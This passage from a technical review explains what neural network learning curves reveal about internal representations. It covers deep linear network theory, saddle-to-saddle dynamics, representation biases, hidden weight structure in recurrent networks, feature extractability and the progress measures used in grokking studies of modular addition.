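The starting weights matter even more. Gradient descent keeps p² − q² constant in a two-layer linear network, so any initial imbalance between the layers persists. Suppose p starts at 10 and q at 0.0001. Their product is 0.001 as before, but p² + q² is now about 100 throughout, and the growth law becomes roughly τ da/dt = 100(s − a). Every mode is half learned at a time of about 0.007, and the learning curves look like those of a one-layer network that trains a hundred times faster. For a mode with s = 4, q grows to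 about 0.4 while p moves only from 10 to 10.008. The network has learned by changing how it reads out its hidden layer, which has hardly changed.

Swapping the two starting values leaves the learning curve unchanged, because the equation for a is symmetric in p and q. But this time the weight into the hidden layer grows about four-thousandfold and the readout hardly changes. A learning curve without stages can therefore result from opposite changes inside the network.

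### Training that changes features and training that does not

Researchers call training "lazy" when the network's internal features barely change and it learns, in effect, to combine them differently, and "rich" when the features change. Small starting weights favour rich training, but Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* that it can also occur with larger starting weights, depending on factors such as the imbalance between layers.

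The best-studied lazy case is a network of infinite width. In the usual mathematical treatment, the random starting weights fix its features, and training only fits a linear model on top of them. It therefore learns like the one-layer network with unequal variances, starting with the patterns its initial features express most strongly. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) notes that these patterns tend to be simple in commonly used architectures. So a network can learn simple things before complex ones without forming any new features, which makes that order poor evidence that its representations developed in stages.

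A network's features can change a great deal during training without the network learning anything, so comparing its initial and final features can mislead. Nam and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a negligible learning rate and very strong weight decay, so that training did little except shrink the weights. The similarity between its initial and final features fell from 1.0 to 0.20, but its accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is chance for ten digits.

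Nam and colleagues propose a different measure, which compares the last hidden layer with the network's outputs. It ranges from 0 to 1. A score of 0 is the richest case, in which the hidden layer contains only the few features that the outputs need, and higher scores mean that the layer is further from this case. They tested the measure by dividing the target outputs by 0.2, 2 and 20, since smaller targets are known to make training lazier. All three networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but their scores were 0.05, 0.11 and 0.56, respectively.

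The measure also detected a change within a single run. A two-layer transformer learning arithmetic modulo 97 had 100% accuracy on its training examples at step 200, but only 5.2% on new ones. By step 3,000, its accuracy on new examples was 99.8%. Between those steps, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.11, so the features had moved closer to the minimum needed while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

Rich training can lead to a worse solution. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues altered the first ten pixels of each MNIST training image to encode the correct digit, and made the same pixels random in the test images. A network with all its layers trained came to rely on those pixels and did poorly on the test, while one with only its last layer trained used the whole image and did better.

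### When the network is not linear

Saxe and colleagues compared their equations with a simulated network whose hidden units used tanh, which is nearly linear for small inputs and flattens out for large ones. On data generated from a branching tree, the network learned the modes at roughly the predicted times. They warned that this agreement probably depended on the task. A tanh network with small weights starts out almost linear, so the equations may describe it well early on, but there is no reason to expect them to stay accurate once the weights have grown.

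The independence of the modes can change. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to sort eight imaginary bugs into two classes. One visible feature gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. The networks used ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and started from small weights. They tended to learn the simple rule first. Rubruck and colleagues argue that learning this rule first hinders learning the exceptions, because features that a network drops early produce almost no activity and so receive only weak corrections.

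They trained some networks on the rule first and gradually introduced exceptions, and trained others in the reverse order, presenting each bug the same total number of times. After training, they classified 51.4% of the rule-first networks as following both the rule and its exceptions, compared with 29.2% of the exceptions-first networks. What a network learned early seems to have affected what it could learn later, unlike in a linear network with uncorrelated inputs, where learning one mode has no effect on another.

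Early learning can also make later learning easier. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* concerns tasks in which only a few of d input variables matter. It defines the leap of a task as, roughly, the largest number of new variables that a network has to discover at once. Its main conjecture is that training time grows like d to the power of the leap, or d² if the leap is smaller than 2. With 100 variables, that is on the order of a million steps for a leap of 3 and ten thousand for a leap of 2. Tasks that can be learned in small increments thus take much less time, because each discovery makes the next one easier. In this theory, unlike that of deep linear networks, the order of learning reflects how later discoveries depend on earlier ones. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for a class of functions in two-layer networks, under extra technical conditions on training.

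### From one plateau to the next

The most general way to extend the linear theory starts from the plateaus in the learning curve. In a two-layer linear network with two modes, s = 4 and s = 1, and a loss equal to half the sum of the squared errors, the loss starts near 8.5, drops to about 0.5 when the network learns the strong mode, stays there for a while, and then falls to zero. On each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction still lowers the loss. Both modes are at zero at the first saddle, and at the second the strong mode is fully learned while the weak one is still at zero.

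*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) proves that similar resting places, where all the slopes of the loss are zero, exist in a wide range of networks, including transformers. For example, suppose a network with two attention heads is at such a point. If we copy one head and divide its output between the original and the copy, the network's outputs stay the same and the slopes are still zero, so the three-head network can come to rest there too. The paper also proves that if two heads have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. A large network can therefore behave like a smaller one for long stretches of training.

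These theorems show that the resting places and the paths between them exist, but not that training follows those paths. To argue that it does, Zhang and colleagues rely partly on heuristic arguments and partly on a detailed analysis of two-layer networks, where they find two different causes of the same staircase.

In linear networks, learning happens in stages because of the structure of the data. When the strongest mode has reached normal size, the second strongest is still at about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where ε is the size of the starting weights and s₁ and s₂ are the two highest singular values. With ε = 0.001 and singular values of 4 and 1, that is about 0.006, so the stages are distinct. With singular values of 4 and 3.6, it is about 0.5, and the stages overlap. In linear self-attention, which omits the softmax that makes attention weights sum to one, the stages come from the random initialization,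 because heads that happen to start with slightly larger weights grow much sooner than the rest.

The two networks also differ internally. On the first plateau after learning begins, the linear network has spread one mode across all its hidden units, while the attention network has one large head and the others are close to zero. Ablating the large head would remove everything the attention network has learned so far, but ablating one hidden unit of the linear network would typically only weaken the mode. These ablation results could not be predicted from the two loss curves alone.

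Complete proofs of the stepwise course cover fewer networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists results for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of data, and describes the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves results about how deep ReLU networks leave their first saddle, at zero weights. Along the best escape route, one pattern in the weights of each deeper layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, which is a factor of 2 in layer 16. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that such networks then move from saddle to saddle.

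Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, approximate training as a repeated cycle in which an inactive unit slowly aligns with a useful feature, then grows quickly. They prove that the approximation becomes exact for one simple kind of linear network as the starting weights shrink to zero. For a network with squared activations that learns modular addition, the approximation predicts that the network acquires its Fourier features, the waves behind the circles in the Clock and the Pizza, one at a time, from largest to smallest magnitude. The order of learning would then identify specific internal parts, though in a much simpler network than the transformers that Zhong and colleagues studied.

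### How far this reaches into transformers

Theoretical work on transformers mostly uses linear attention, because its equations are easier to solve, and tests it on in-context learning, where a model picks up a rule from examples in its input without any change to its weights. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, compares two ways of writing the same calculation. An attention head measures how well two positions match using two sets of weights, the query and the key, which can also be multiplied together into a single set. As with depth, the arrangement of the weights affects the course of learning. The loss falls in one abrupt drop with a single set but in steps with separate sets, and at each step the model takes account of one more of the main directions in which its inputs vary.

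Other exact results depend on choosing starting weights that separate the problem into independent parts. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the query and key weights begin as multiples of the identity matrix, so the model can only stretch or shrink its inputs along directions that stay fixed during training. The analysis gives how fast the model learns along each direction, but it therefore cannot show how a model would find new ones. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solve the training dynamics of a single linear head that learns from a limited number of examples, and use the solution to study when it memorises them and when it generalises.

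Analyses of fuller forms of attention give less complete answers. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) approximates training near each saddle in turn. In the first stage, the query and key weights stay at their small initial size while other weights grow rapidly along a single pattern. An early fall in such a model's loss therefore doesn't show that its attention heads have learned where to attend. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies several ordinary attention heads learning together, and argues that separating the heads or freezing some of the weights to simplify the analysis would hide how the stages arise. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* hypothesizes that its results for linear transformers extend to ordinary ones, and tests this with measurements.

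Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) give perhaps the closest match between a proof and an observed plateau in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences in which each token depended on the previous three. The best way to predict the next token is to find earlier places where the same three tokens occurred and count what came next. Cruder methods match only the last two tokens or the last one, or just count how often each token has appeared. During training, the loss plateaued at the levels these cruder methods would achieve, one after another.

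For a simplified two-layer transformer, the slopes of the loss at each cruder solution provably approach zero as the sequences and the weights become infinitely large. A model that makes perfect use of the last token and ignores the rest makes errors that are unrelated to anything it responds to, so no small change to its weights gives a first-order improvement. This explains why training would slow down if it reached such a solution, but the proof does not show that training reaches one.

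The evidence that the model uses only the last token during the plateau is that its loss matches that of a model that always does. But the loss is an average, so a model that used three tokens in some places and none in others could have the same loss. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to take a checkpoint from the plateau and change the token two places back. If the model uses only the last token, its predictions should stay almost the same.

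## Can networks that behave alike differ inside because of how they learned?

Two networks can give the same answers and still represent their inputs differently because they learned things in a different order. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained networks to report several features, or properties, of the same input, such as whether a sentence contains a certain word, and controlled which feature each network learned first.

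### Two features, computed equally well

Their simplest network was a four-layer MLP that received 32 binary digits and gave two answers. The easy answer was the value of one particular digit. The hard answer was whether the sum of four other digits was odd or even. The two answers were statistically independent, and the remaining 27 digits were irrelevant to both. By the end of training, the network got both answers right on every new input it was tested on.

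To measure how strongly the network represented a feature, Lampinen and colleagues took the last hidden layer and used linear regression to predict the activity of every unit from the feature's value alone. They then computed

R² = 1 − (average of ‖φ − φ̂‖²) / (average of ‖φ‖²)

where φ is the vector of hidden activity, measured from its average, and φ̂ is the prediction. R² is the share of the variation in hidden activity that the feature accounts for. In a follow-up, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, put it at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

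The network had learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. To test whether this order caused the difference, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on one feature until they mastered it, then introduced the other. Starting with the easy feature changed little, since networks learn it first anyway. Starting with the hard feature narrowed the gap, although the easy feature remained stronger. The order of learning had changed the networks' representations in a way that did not show in their answers.

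Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute the hard feature in several ways. In a simpler case, a network deciding whether exactly one of two digits is 1 can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The two methods produce different intermediate results, which a regression on the final answer can miss. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate label for every pattern of the relevant digits (sixteen patterns for four digits), which covers any method that uses those digits alone. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together, but in networks that had learned the hard feature first, it disappeared or, in some cases, reversed slightly in favor of the hard feature.

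Inferring that a network learned its most strongly represented feature first is risky, because other things also affect strength. In transformers that output several features one after another, those output earlier tended to be stronger. In transformers trained on English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, were stronger near the output than binary features, such as whether that noun is plural. MLPs represented features present in 10% of the training examples more weakly than equally difficult ones present in 50%, perhaps because they learned the rarer ones later.

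In some networks, the order in which features are learned also fails to predict how strongly the network represents them. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image classifier to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest for both kinds to learn, and shape the hardest. The plain convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, as expected, but the ResNets, which have extra connections that carry activity past some layers, represented shape most strongly. When each image contained three objects and each question had only two possible answers, the ResNets instead represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

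Strength can also shift after a network has learned both features. In MLPs trained with Adam (a common variant of gradient descent) and moderate dropout (which switches off random units during training), the easy feature was still dominant when the network already did quite well on the hard one, but the hard feature was slightly stronger by the end of training. So the order of learning is useful evidence about strength only if we already know how order and strength are related in that kind of network, under that kind of training.

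### Why a strong representation need not be an important one

In the first MLP, the easy feature accounted for about ten times as much variation as the hard one. Each feature has two equally common values, so the easy feature's values are √10, or about 3.2, times as far apart in the hidden layer as the hard feature's. The next layer can cancel this difference completely if its weights for the hard feature are 3.2 times as large, which gives both features an equally strong effect on the network's answers.

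Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network uses both representations. They computed the average difference in hidden activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference. They could reverse the network's answer about either feature on every test input without changing its answers about the other, unless the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected if its two values are represented closer together. A feature's strength therefore affects how easily a disturbance inside the network can corrupt it, even when strength is a poor guide to how much the network relies on that feature.

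The easy feature's representation kept growing long after the network had learned to compute that feature, and it grew especially fast while the network was learning the hard feature. A researcher who tracked only the easy feature's representation might mistakenly conclude that the network was still learning to compute it.

Many popular methods pick out whatever varies most, so they tend to find the easy feature first. Principal component analysis, for example, summarises activity by the few directions along which it varies most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its output for the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four. Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Two networks that each computed whether a sum of digits was odd or even, but over different digits, looked less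 similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features.

Ablation and similar experiments help only once a researcher has found something to test. *Representation biases* points out that researchers usually choose their targets with the same variance-based methods, so they can correctly show that the easy feature matters and never discover the hard one. It defends the word "bias" on the grounds that researchers draw biased conclusions from the differences in strength, even though those differences reflect real differences between the features and have real effects. It recommends describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, so that researchers can notice any part of it that the representations found so far don't explain.

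### When does behaviour determine the representation?

The experiments show that networks with the same behaviour can have different representations, but they don't show how different those representations can be. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work this out exactly for linear networks with two layers of weights, the kind whose learning equations Saxe and colleagues solved.

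A two-layer linear network turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. If Q is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because Q⁻¹Q cancels. This replacement can stretch and skew the hidden activity in almost any way. Braun and colleagues describe the hidden activity with a similarity matrix, which compares the activity for every pair of training inputs. Rotating the hidden activity doesn't affect this matrix, but stretching it does.

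They divide the networks that best fit the training data into a general class and three narrower ones. The networks in each narrower class also minimize a particular quantity. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries.

| Class of solution | What is as small as possible | What determines the hidden similarities |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing further | Almost nothing: they can vary freely |
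| Least-squares | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost nothing: they can vary freely |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activity plus size of W₂ | Mainly the target outputs |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | The inputs and the target outputs |

Braun and colleagues illustrated the first two classes with a network that places items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden activity, plotted as points, forms the outline of an elephant. For the last two classes, the training data completely determine the similarity matrix, so anyone who knows the data and the class can calculate it without examining the network. The two classes generally have different matrices, but the matrices are the same when the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally.

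The smallest example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output. Its weights are a and b, and it multiplies its input by ab. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply the input by 1, but for an input of 1, the hidden activity is 1 in the first network and 10 in the second. Fitting the data determines only the product ab. If we also minimize a² + b², the weights must be equal in size, which leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1). This sum is 2 for both of these and 100.01 for (10, 0.1).

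Braun and colleagues then asked what would favour the solutions with predictable representations. They found that tolerance of noise in the weights does, because in general the minimum representation-norm solutions tolerate it best. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight of our small network and give the network an input of 1, the average squared error in the output is 0.01(a² + b²) + 0.0001, which is about 0.02 for (1, 1) and 1.00 for (10, 0.1). Tolerance of noisy inputs does not favour these solutions. If we add the same amount of noise to the input instead, the average squared error is 0.01 for both pairs of weights, since the noise passes through the same product. Doing well on new data does not favour them either, because networks in the freer classes can do equally well.

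They found a similar freedom in nonlinear networks. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activity until the patterns for 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still classified the training images the same way. In other networks, they changed the weights in ways that exactly preserve the outputs, for instance by multiplying a unit's incoming weights by some number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. The test error did not rise without noise, but several of the altered networks deteriorated faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights.

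This analysis describes which solutions exist, regardless of how a network reaches them, so it gives no reason to expect an elephant from ordinary training. To know which class a network belongs to, one needs to examine its weights or know something about how it learned.

### Training a network further to find out how it is built

The two small networks respond identically to every input, but they respond differently to training. If the loss is half the squared error and e is the target product minus the current one, the growth law from the linear theory becomes

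d(ab)/dt = (a² + b²)e.

For an error of 1, the product changes at a rate of 2 in the network with weights (1, 1) and 100.01 in the network with weights (10, 0.1). If we move the target from 1 to 2, the first network gets halfway there in about 0.27 units of time and the second in about 0.007, so an observer who sees only the outputs can now tell them apart.

As before, swapping the two weights doesn't change the curve: (0.1, 10) also gives a rate of 100.01, although the hidden activity is a hundred times smaller. The observer could distinguish the two networks by freezing a and training only b. The rate is then a²e, so for an error of 1 it is 100 when a is 10 and 0.01 when a is 0.1.

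By the same formula, a slow start in the original learning curve is strong evidence about this network's final hidden representation. If the product barely moves at first although the error is large, an observer who knows the step size can conclude that a² + b² is small, so the difference between a² and b² must be small too. Gradient descent keeps that difference constant, as the linear theory showed, so the weights must end up nearly equal in size. This makes the network close to a minimum weight-norm solution and determines its hidden activity, except for the sign. A fast start shows only that at least one weight was large, not which one.

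### Ten numbers in a recurrent network

*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) extends this idea to recurrent networks, whose hidden units feed back into each other over time. The simplest network in the paper is linear and has four adjustable vectors, each with one number per unit. The vector m distributes the input across the units, and z reads the output from them. A feedback loop reads a single signal from the units through v and sends it back through u. At every moment, the hidden activity is a weighted sum of m and u.

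The overlap of two vectors is the average product of their matching entries. Four overlaps completely determine how the network's output depends on its input:

| Loss-visible overlap | What it controls |
|---|---|
| z with m | How much of the input reaches the output directly |
| z with u | How much of the feedback signal reaches the output |
| v with m | How much of the input enters the loop |
| v with u | How much of the feedback signal stays in the loop |

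Ger and Barak call six other quantities loss-invisible, because changing them does not affect the loss as long as the first four stay the same. They are the overlap of m with u, the overlap of z with v, and the average squared entry of each of the four vectors, which measures its length. In the two-weight network, a² and b² are loss-invisible, but the product ab is not.

The invisible quantities enter as soon as the network learns. Write g for the slope of the loss with respect to a visible overlap. Apart from a constant factor, the overlap of z with m changes at the rate

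−[(‖m‖² + ‖z‖²) g(z,m) + (m·u) g(z,u) + (z·v) g(v,m)]

where ‖m‖² and ‖z‖² are the squared lengths and m·u and z·v are the two invisible overlaps. The first term has the same form as the rule for two weights. The other two terms mean that pressure to change one overlap also moves another, by an amount that depends on the angles between the vectors. Together, the ten quantities determine the whole course of learning, however many units the network has.

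Ger and Barak tested this on a pair of networks that shared all four visible overlaps but differed in some of the invisible ones, including the length of u and the overlap of m with u. The networks gave identical outputs, even when noise disturbed their inputs. The researchers then trained both to smooth a random signal by averaging over the recent past, and the outputs soon diverged. Only one network's loss stalled on a plateau before falling. The equations for the ten quantities predicted both loss curves.

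They also describe the hidden activity of the two networks as indistinguishable before this training. The amounts of m and u are the same at each moment, but the activity of the individual units also depends on the vectors themselves. If u is longer in one network, the same amount of u produces larger activity, so recording every unit could have revealed a difference without any training. The theory does allow for a stricter case. Adding to z a component at right angles to both m and u would leave the output and the activity of every unit unchanged, but it would make z longer and so change how the network learns. Further training would then reveal a difference in the connections that no recording of activity could.

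Both networks use the same algorithm. They mix the input with a feedback signal in the same proportions and read out the result in the same way, differing only in the lengths and angles of the vectors that carry out these steps. A plateau in one learning curve but not the other is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute their answers differently, because networks that compute them in the same way can also produce it. Before using further training to test between two algorithms, a researcher would have to show that differences like those in length and angle could not account for the result.

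Further training may also fail to reveal a network's past. Ger and Barak trained the linear network on one task, then on a second, then on the first again. All ten quantities returned to the values they had after the first round. The reason is the same as in the two-weight network, where a² − b² never changes, so restoring the product restores both weights. How such a network learns next depends on where it started and what it currently computes, so training on the second task has no lasting effect. Training with Adam broke this rule, as did adding random errors to the training targets, which made the invisible quantities drift while the visible ones hardly changed.

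Nonlinear networks can retain a trace of their past without such noise. In these networks, three of the invisible quantities (the lengths of m and u, and their overlap) become visible in the output because they determine how strongly the nonlinearity flattens the activity, while the other three stay invisible. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of nonlinear networks with identical starting points. One member of each pair first learned to store the sign of the latest input pulse, and the other to add up its input over time. All twenty then learned to imitate the same additional network. After the researchers added a little noise to the measurements, a classifier could still identify which task a network had learned first from the invisible quantities, but it did no better than chance from the visible ones.

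These equations cover networks with a single feedback signal. In the nonlinear case, they also assume that the entries of the four vectors follow a bell curve. The researchers found that this assumption held for small learning rates but not for larger ones or for Adam. Nobody has a comparable list of invisible quantities for a large language model.

### Which features will a network use next?

Language models often contain information that they fail to use. Tests on BERT, an early language model, can recover who did what to whom in a sentence with more than 90% accuracy. Yet after further training, called fine-tuning, on judging whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the words were the same. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*,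 proposed that whether a model uses a feature after fine-tuning depends on how easily the model can extract each feature beforehand.

They measured this by training the model to detect a feature on successively larger blocks of examples. At each step, they counted how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels of the next block to someone who already had the model's predictions. The total, called the feature's description length, is small if the model soon makes accurate predictions. All of the model's weights could change during this process, so taking the measurement trains the model further. The description length reflects how quickly the model learns to detect a feature, whereas an ordinary probe shows only whether the feature is there.

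Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned models on tasks with a target feature, which always gave the right answer, and a shortcut, which usually accompanied it. They varied how many training examples contained the shortcut without the target, since these examples are evidence that the shortcut is unreliable. In an artificial task with sequences of ten numbers, the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, a small network stopped relying on the shortcut once 0.1% of the training examples contained the shortcut alone. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when such examples made up a large share of the training data.

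They repeated the experiment with 20 sets of English sentences, in which the target was a grammatical rule and the shortcut was something like sentence length or tense. For each set, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to become almost perfect. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

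Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that a feature's ease of extraction causes its later use. The MLP experiments make a causal link more plausible. Lampinen and colleagues took networks that had mastered both an easy and a hard feature, and trained new classifiers on their hidden activity to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. The networks had already learned to compute the hard feature, so its difficulty cannot fully explain this preference. Gradient descent could explain it through a simple mechanism. If a feature has amplitude A in the hidden layer, a new output weight that starts at zero initially grows at a rate proportional to A. The feature's effect on the output is A times that weight, so its influence initially grows at a rate proportional to A². A feature with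 ten times the variance therefore gains influence ten times as fast at first.

Ease of extraction is a better predictor of which shortcuts a model will avoid than of what it will use instead. The English test sets did not include sentences with the target but without the shortcut, which are often hard to construct, so a model could have scored perfectly by requiring both features. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, included such cases when they fine-tuned GPT-2 with rewards for writing positive or negative film reviews. In three tasks with progressively harder-to-extract targets, the model needed counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50% to stop following the shortcut. But more counterexamples did not reliably help on prompts that contained only the target, and in most of the tasks the model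 failed to learn the right response to them. The results exclude runs that failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature.

The amount of pretraining also affects this preference. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) trained versions of RoBERTa from scratch on between one million and one billion words. Models with little pretraining already represented the linguistic features it tested, but when fine-tuned on examples that fitted both a linguistic and a superficial feature, they strongly preferred the superficial one. So a model fine-tuned from an early checkpoint may ignore a linguistic feature even if a probe finds it there.

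## What did the training of small arithmetic networks reveal about their algorithm?

Researchers have worked out much of the algorithm that small transformers learn for adding numbers. This gives them a rare chance to check how much of it they could have inferred from the training history alone.

### Grokking

These networks soon answer every training example correctly but fail on almost everything else. Much later, with no new examples, they begin to answer the rest correctly too. Power and colleagues, who first reported this delayed generalisation, called it grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that researchers soon found grokking in other kinds of network, though some had suspected it was peculiar to transformers.

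Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied addition modulo 113. Their main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 units. It received two numbers and an equals sign, and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. Each of the 40,000 training steps used all the training pairs and applied weight decay.

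Accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100%. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around step 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100%.

### The algorithm in the finished network

Nanda and colleagues first analyzed the fully trained network and found that it uses the algorithm Zhong and colleagues later called the Clock. The network places each number n on several circles, at the angle wn, and each circle adds cos(w(a + b − c)) to the score of a candidate answer c. Here w = 2πk/113, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency, meaning the number of times n goes around the circle as it increases from 0 to 113. This network relies on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

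For example, to compute 3 + 4 modulo 5 on a single circle of frequency 1, the network would score each candidate answer c by cos(2π(7 − c)/5). For c = 2, the angle is exactly one full turn and the score is 1. The candidates 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81, so the network would choose 2.

The network never receives the sum 7, so it has to find the angle of the sum from the positions of 3 and 4. Two standard identities do this:

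cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

On the five-number circle, 3 has the coordinates (−0.81, −0.59) and 4 has (0.31, −0.95). Applying the identities to these coordinates gives (−0.81, 0.59), the position of 2. The last step scores every candidate by comparing its position with this point, so 2 scores highest.

One circle is not enough to separate 113 numbers, because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, since eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. Adding the scores from the two circles gives the right answer 2 and this wrong one about 0.01. The other frequencies help rule out other wrong answers with high scores.

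Several kinds of evidence support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 MLP units, 433 followed a simple formula at a single frequency, and replacing their real activity with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. Ablation gave the most direct evidence. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the scores was apparently noise.

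### Measuring the algorithm while it forms

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to track how much the network relied on them at each point in training. To compute the restricted loss, they kept only the parts of the scores that vary with a + b at the key frequencies, plus a constant. This loss is low if the trigonometric algorithm is enough to give the right answers. To compute the excluded loss, they removed those parts, kept everything else and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss is low if the network can answer the training pairs without the algorithm, for example by having memorised them.

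| Phase | Steps | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the ordinary learning curves are almost flat. The network gets the same training pairs right at step 9,000 as at step 2,000, and still does badly on unseen ones. But the rising excluded loss shows that it has come to depend on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because each measurement is an ablation. The restricted loss begins to fall well before performance on unseen pairs improves, so the general algorithm is already forming while the remaining memorisation interferes with its answers.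 Performance on unseen pairs improves only in the last phase, when the network loses what is left of the memorisation.

Accuracy jumped partly because it counts each answer as simply right or wrong. Suppose that, for some unseen pair, the trigonometric part of the scores puts the right answer ahead of a wrong one by g points, while leftover memorisation puts the wrong one ahead by 8. If g rises steadily from 0 to 10, the answer is wrong for the first four-fifths of that time and right afterwards. If many pairs cross over at about the same time, accuracy jumps. This can't fully explain the suddenness, because the loss has no such threshold and it dropped suddenly too. The sum of the squared weights also fell sharply during cleanup, so the change inside the network did speed up.

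Researchers could not have taken these measurements during the original run, because the definitions use frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network. Four more runs with different seeds learned other frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31. The researchers mention a variant that doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network uses. It computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the highest, but someone would have to know that the algorithm uses waves before thinking of it. Barak and colleagues, who introduced progress measures in 2022, had instead proved that training would amplify a certain mechanism before they defined a measure for it.

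Restricted and excluded loss are both defined by the frequencies that the final network uses. If a mechanism used other frequencies for a while and then disappeared, restricted loss would miss it and excluded loss would not distinguish it from memorisation. In the main network, the layer that first represents the numbers had a sixth strong frequency that later parts hardly used, and neither measure can show whether it mattered earlier in training.

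The measures also did not forecast the jump. Nanda and colleagues write that they had no general way to predict when grokking would happen, although a course page from Bau Lab states that tracking the circuits could have predicted it 2,000 epochs early. Memorisation finished at around step 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times.

### What the learning curve alone would have supported

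A researcher who had only the accuracy curves would see a long stretch of perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. She could safely conclude that the network's answers did not yet come from a general method. By the later part of that stretch the network already contained one, but she would probably conclude that it did not. After test accuracy jumped, she could conclude that the network had acquired a general method, since memorising 30% of the pairs would not give the right answers to the others, but she could not work out from the curves what the method was.

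The delay is weak evidence of which algorithm a network has learned. When Nanda and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 60% or more of the pairs, it generalised immediately but still learned the trigonometric algorithm. At 60%, the sum of cosines explained 96.4% of the variation in its scores. The delay can also occur without trigonometry. In another of their tasks, the network had to pick out the one number from 10 to 19 in a sequence of smaller numbers. It grokked with 512 training examples, but not with an unlimited supply of new ones. The shape of the curve depended heavily on the amount of data, so someone who treated a delay as the sign of the trigonometric algorithm would have missed the algorithm in the first task and wrongly inferred it in the second.

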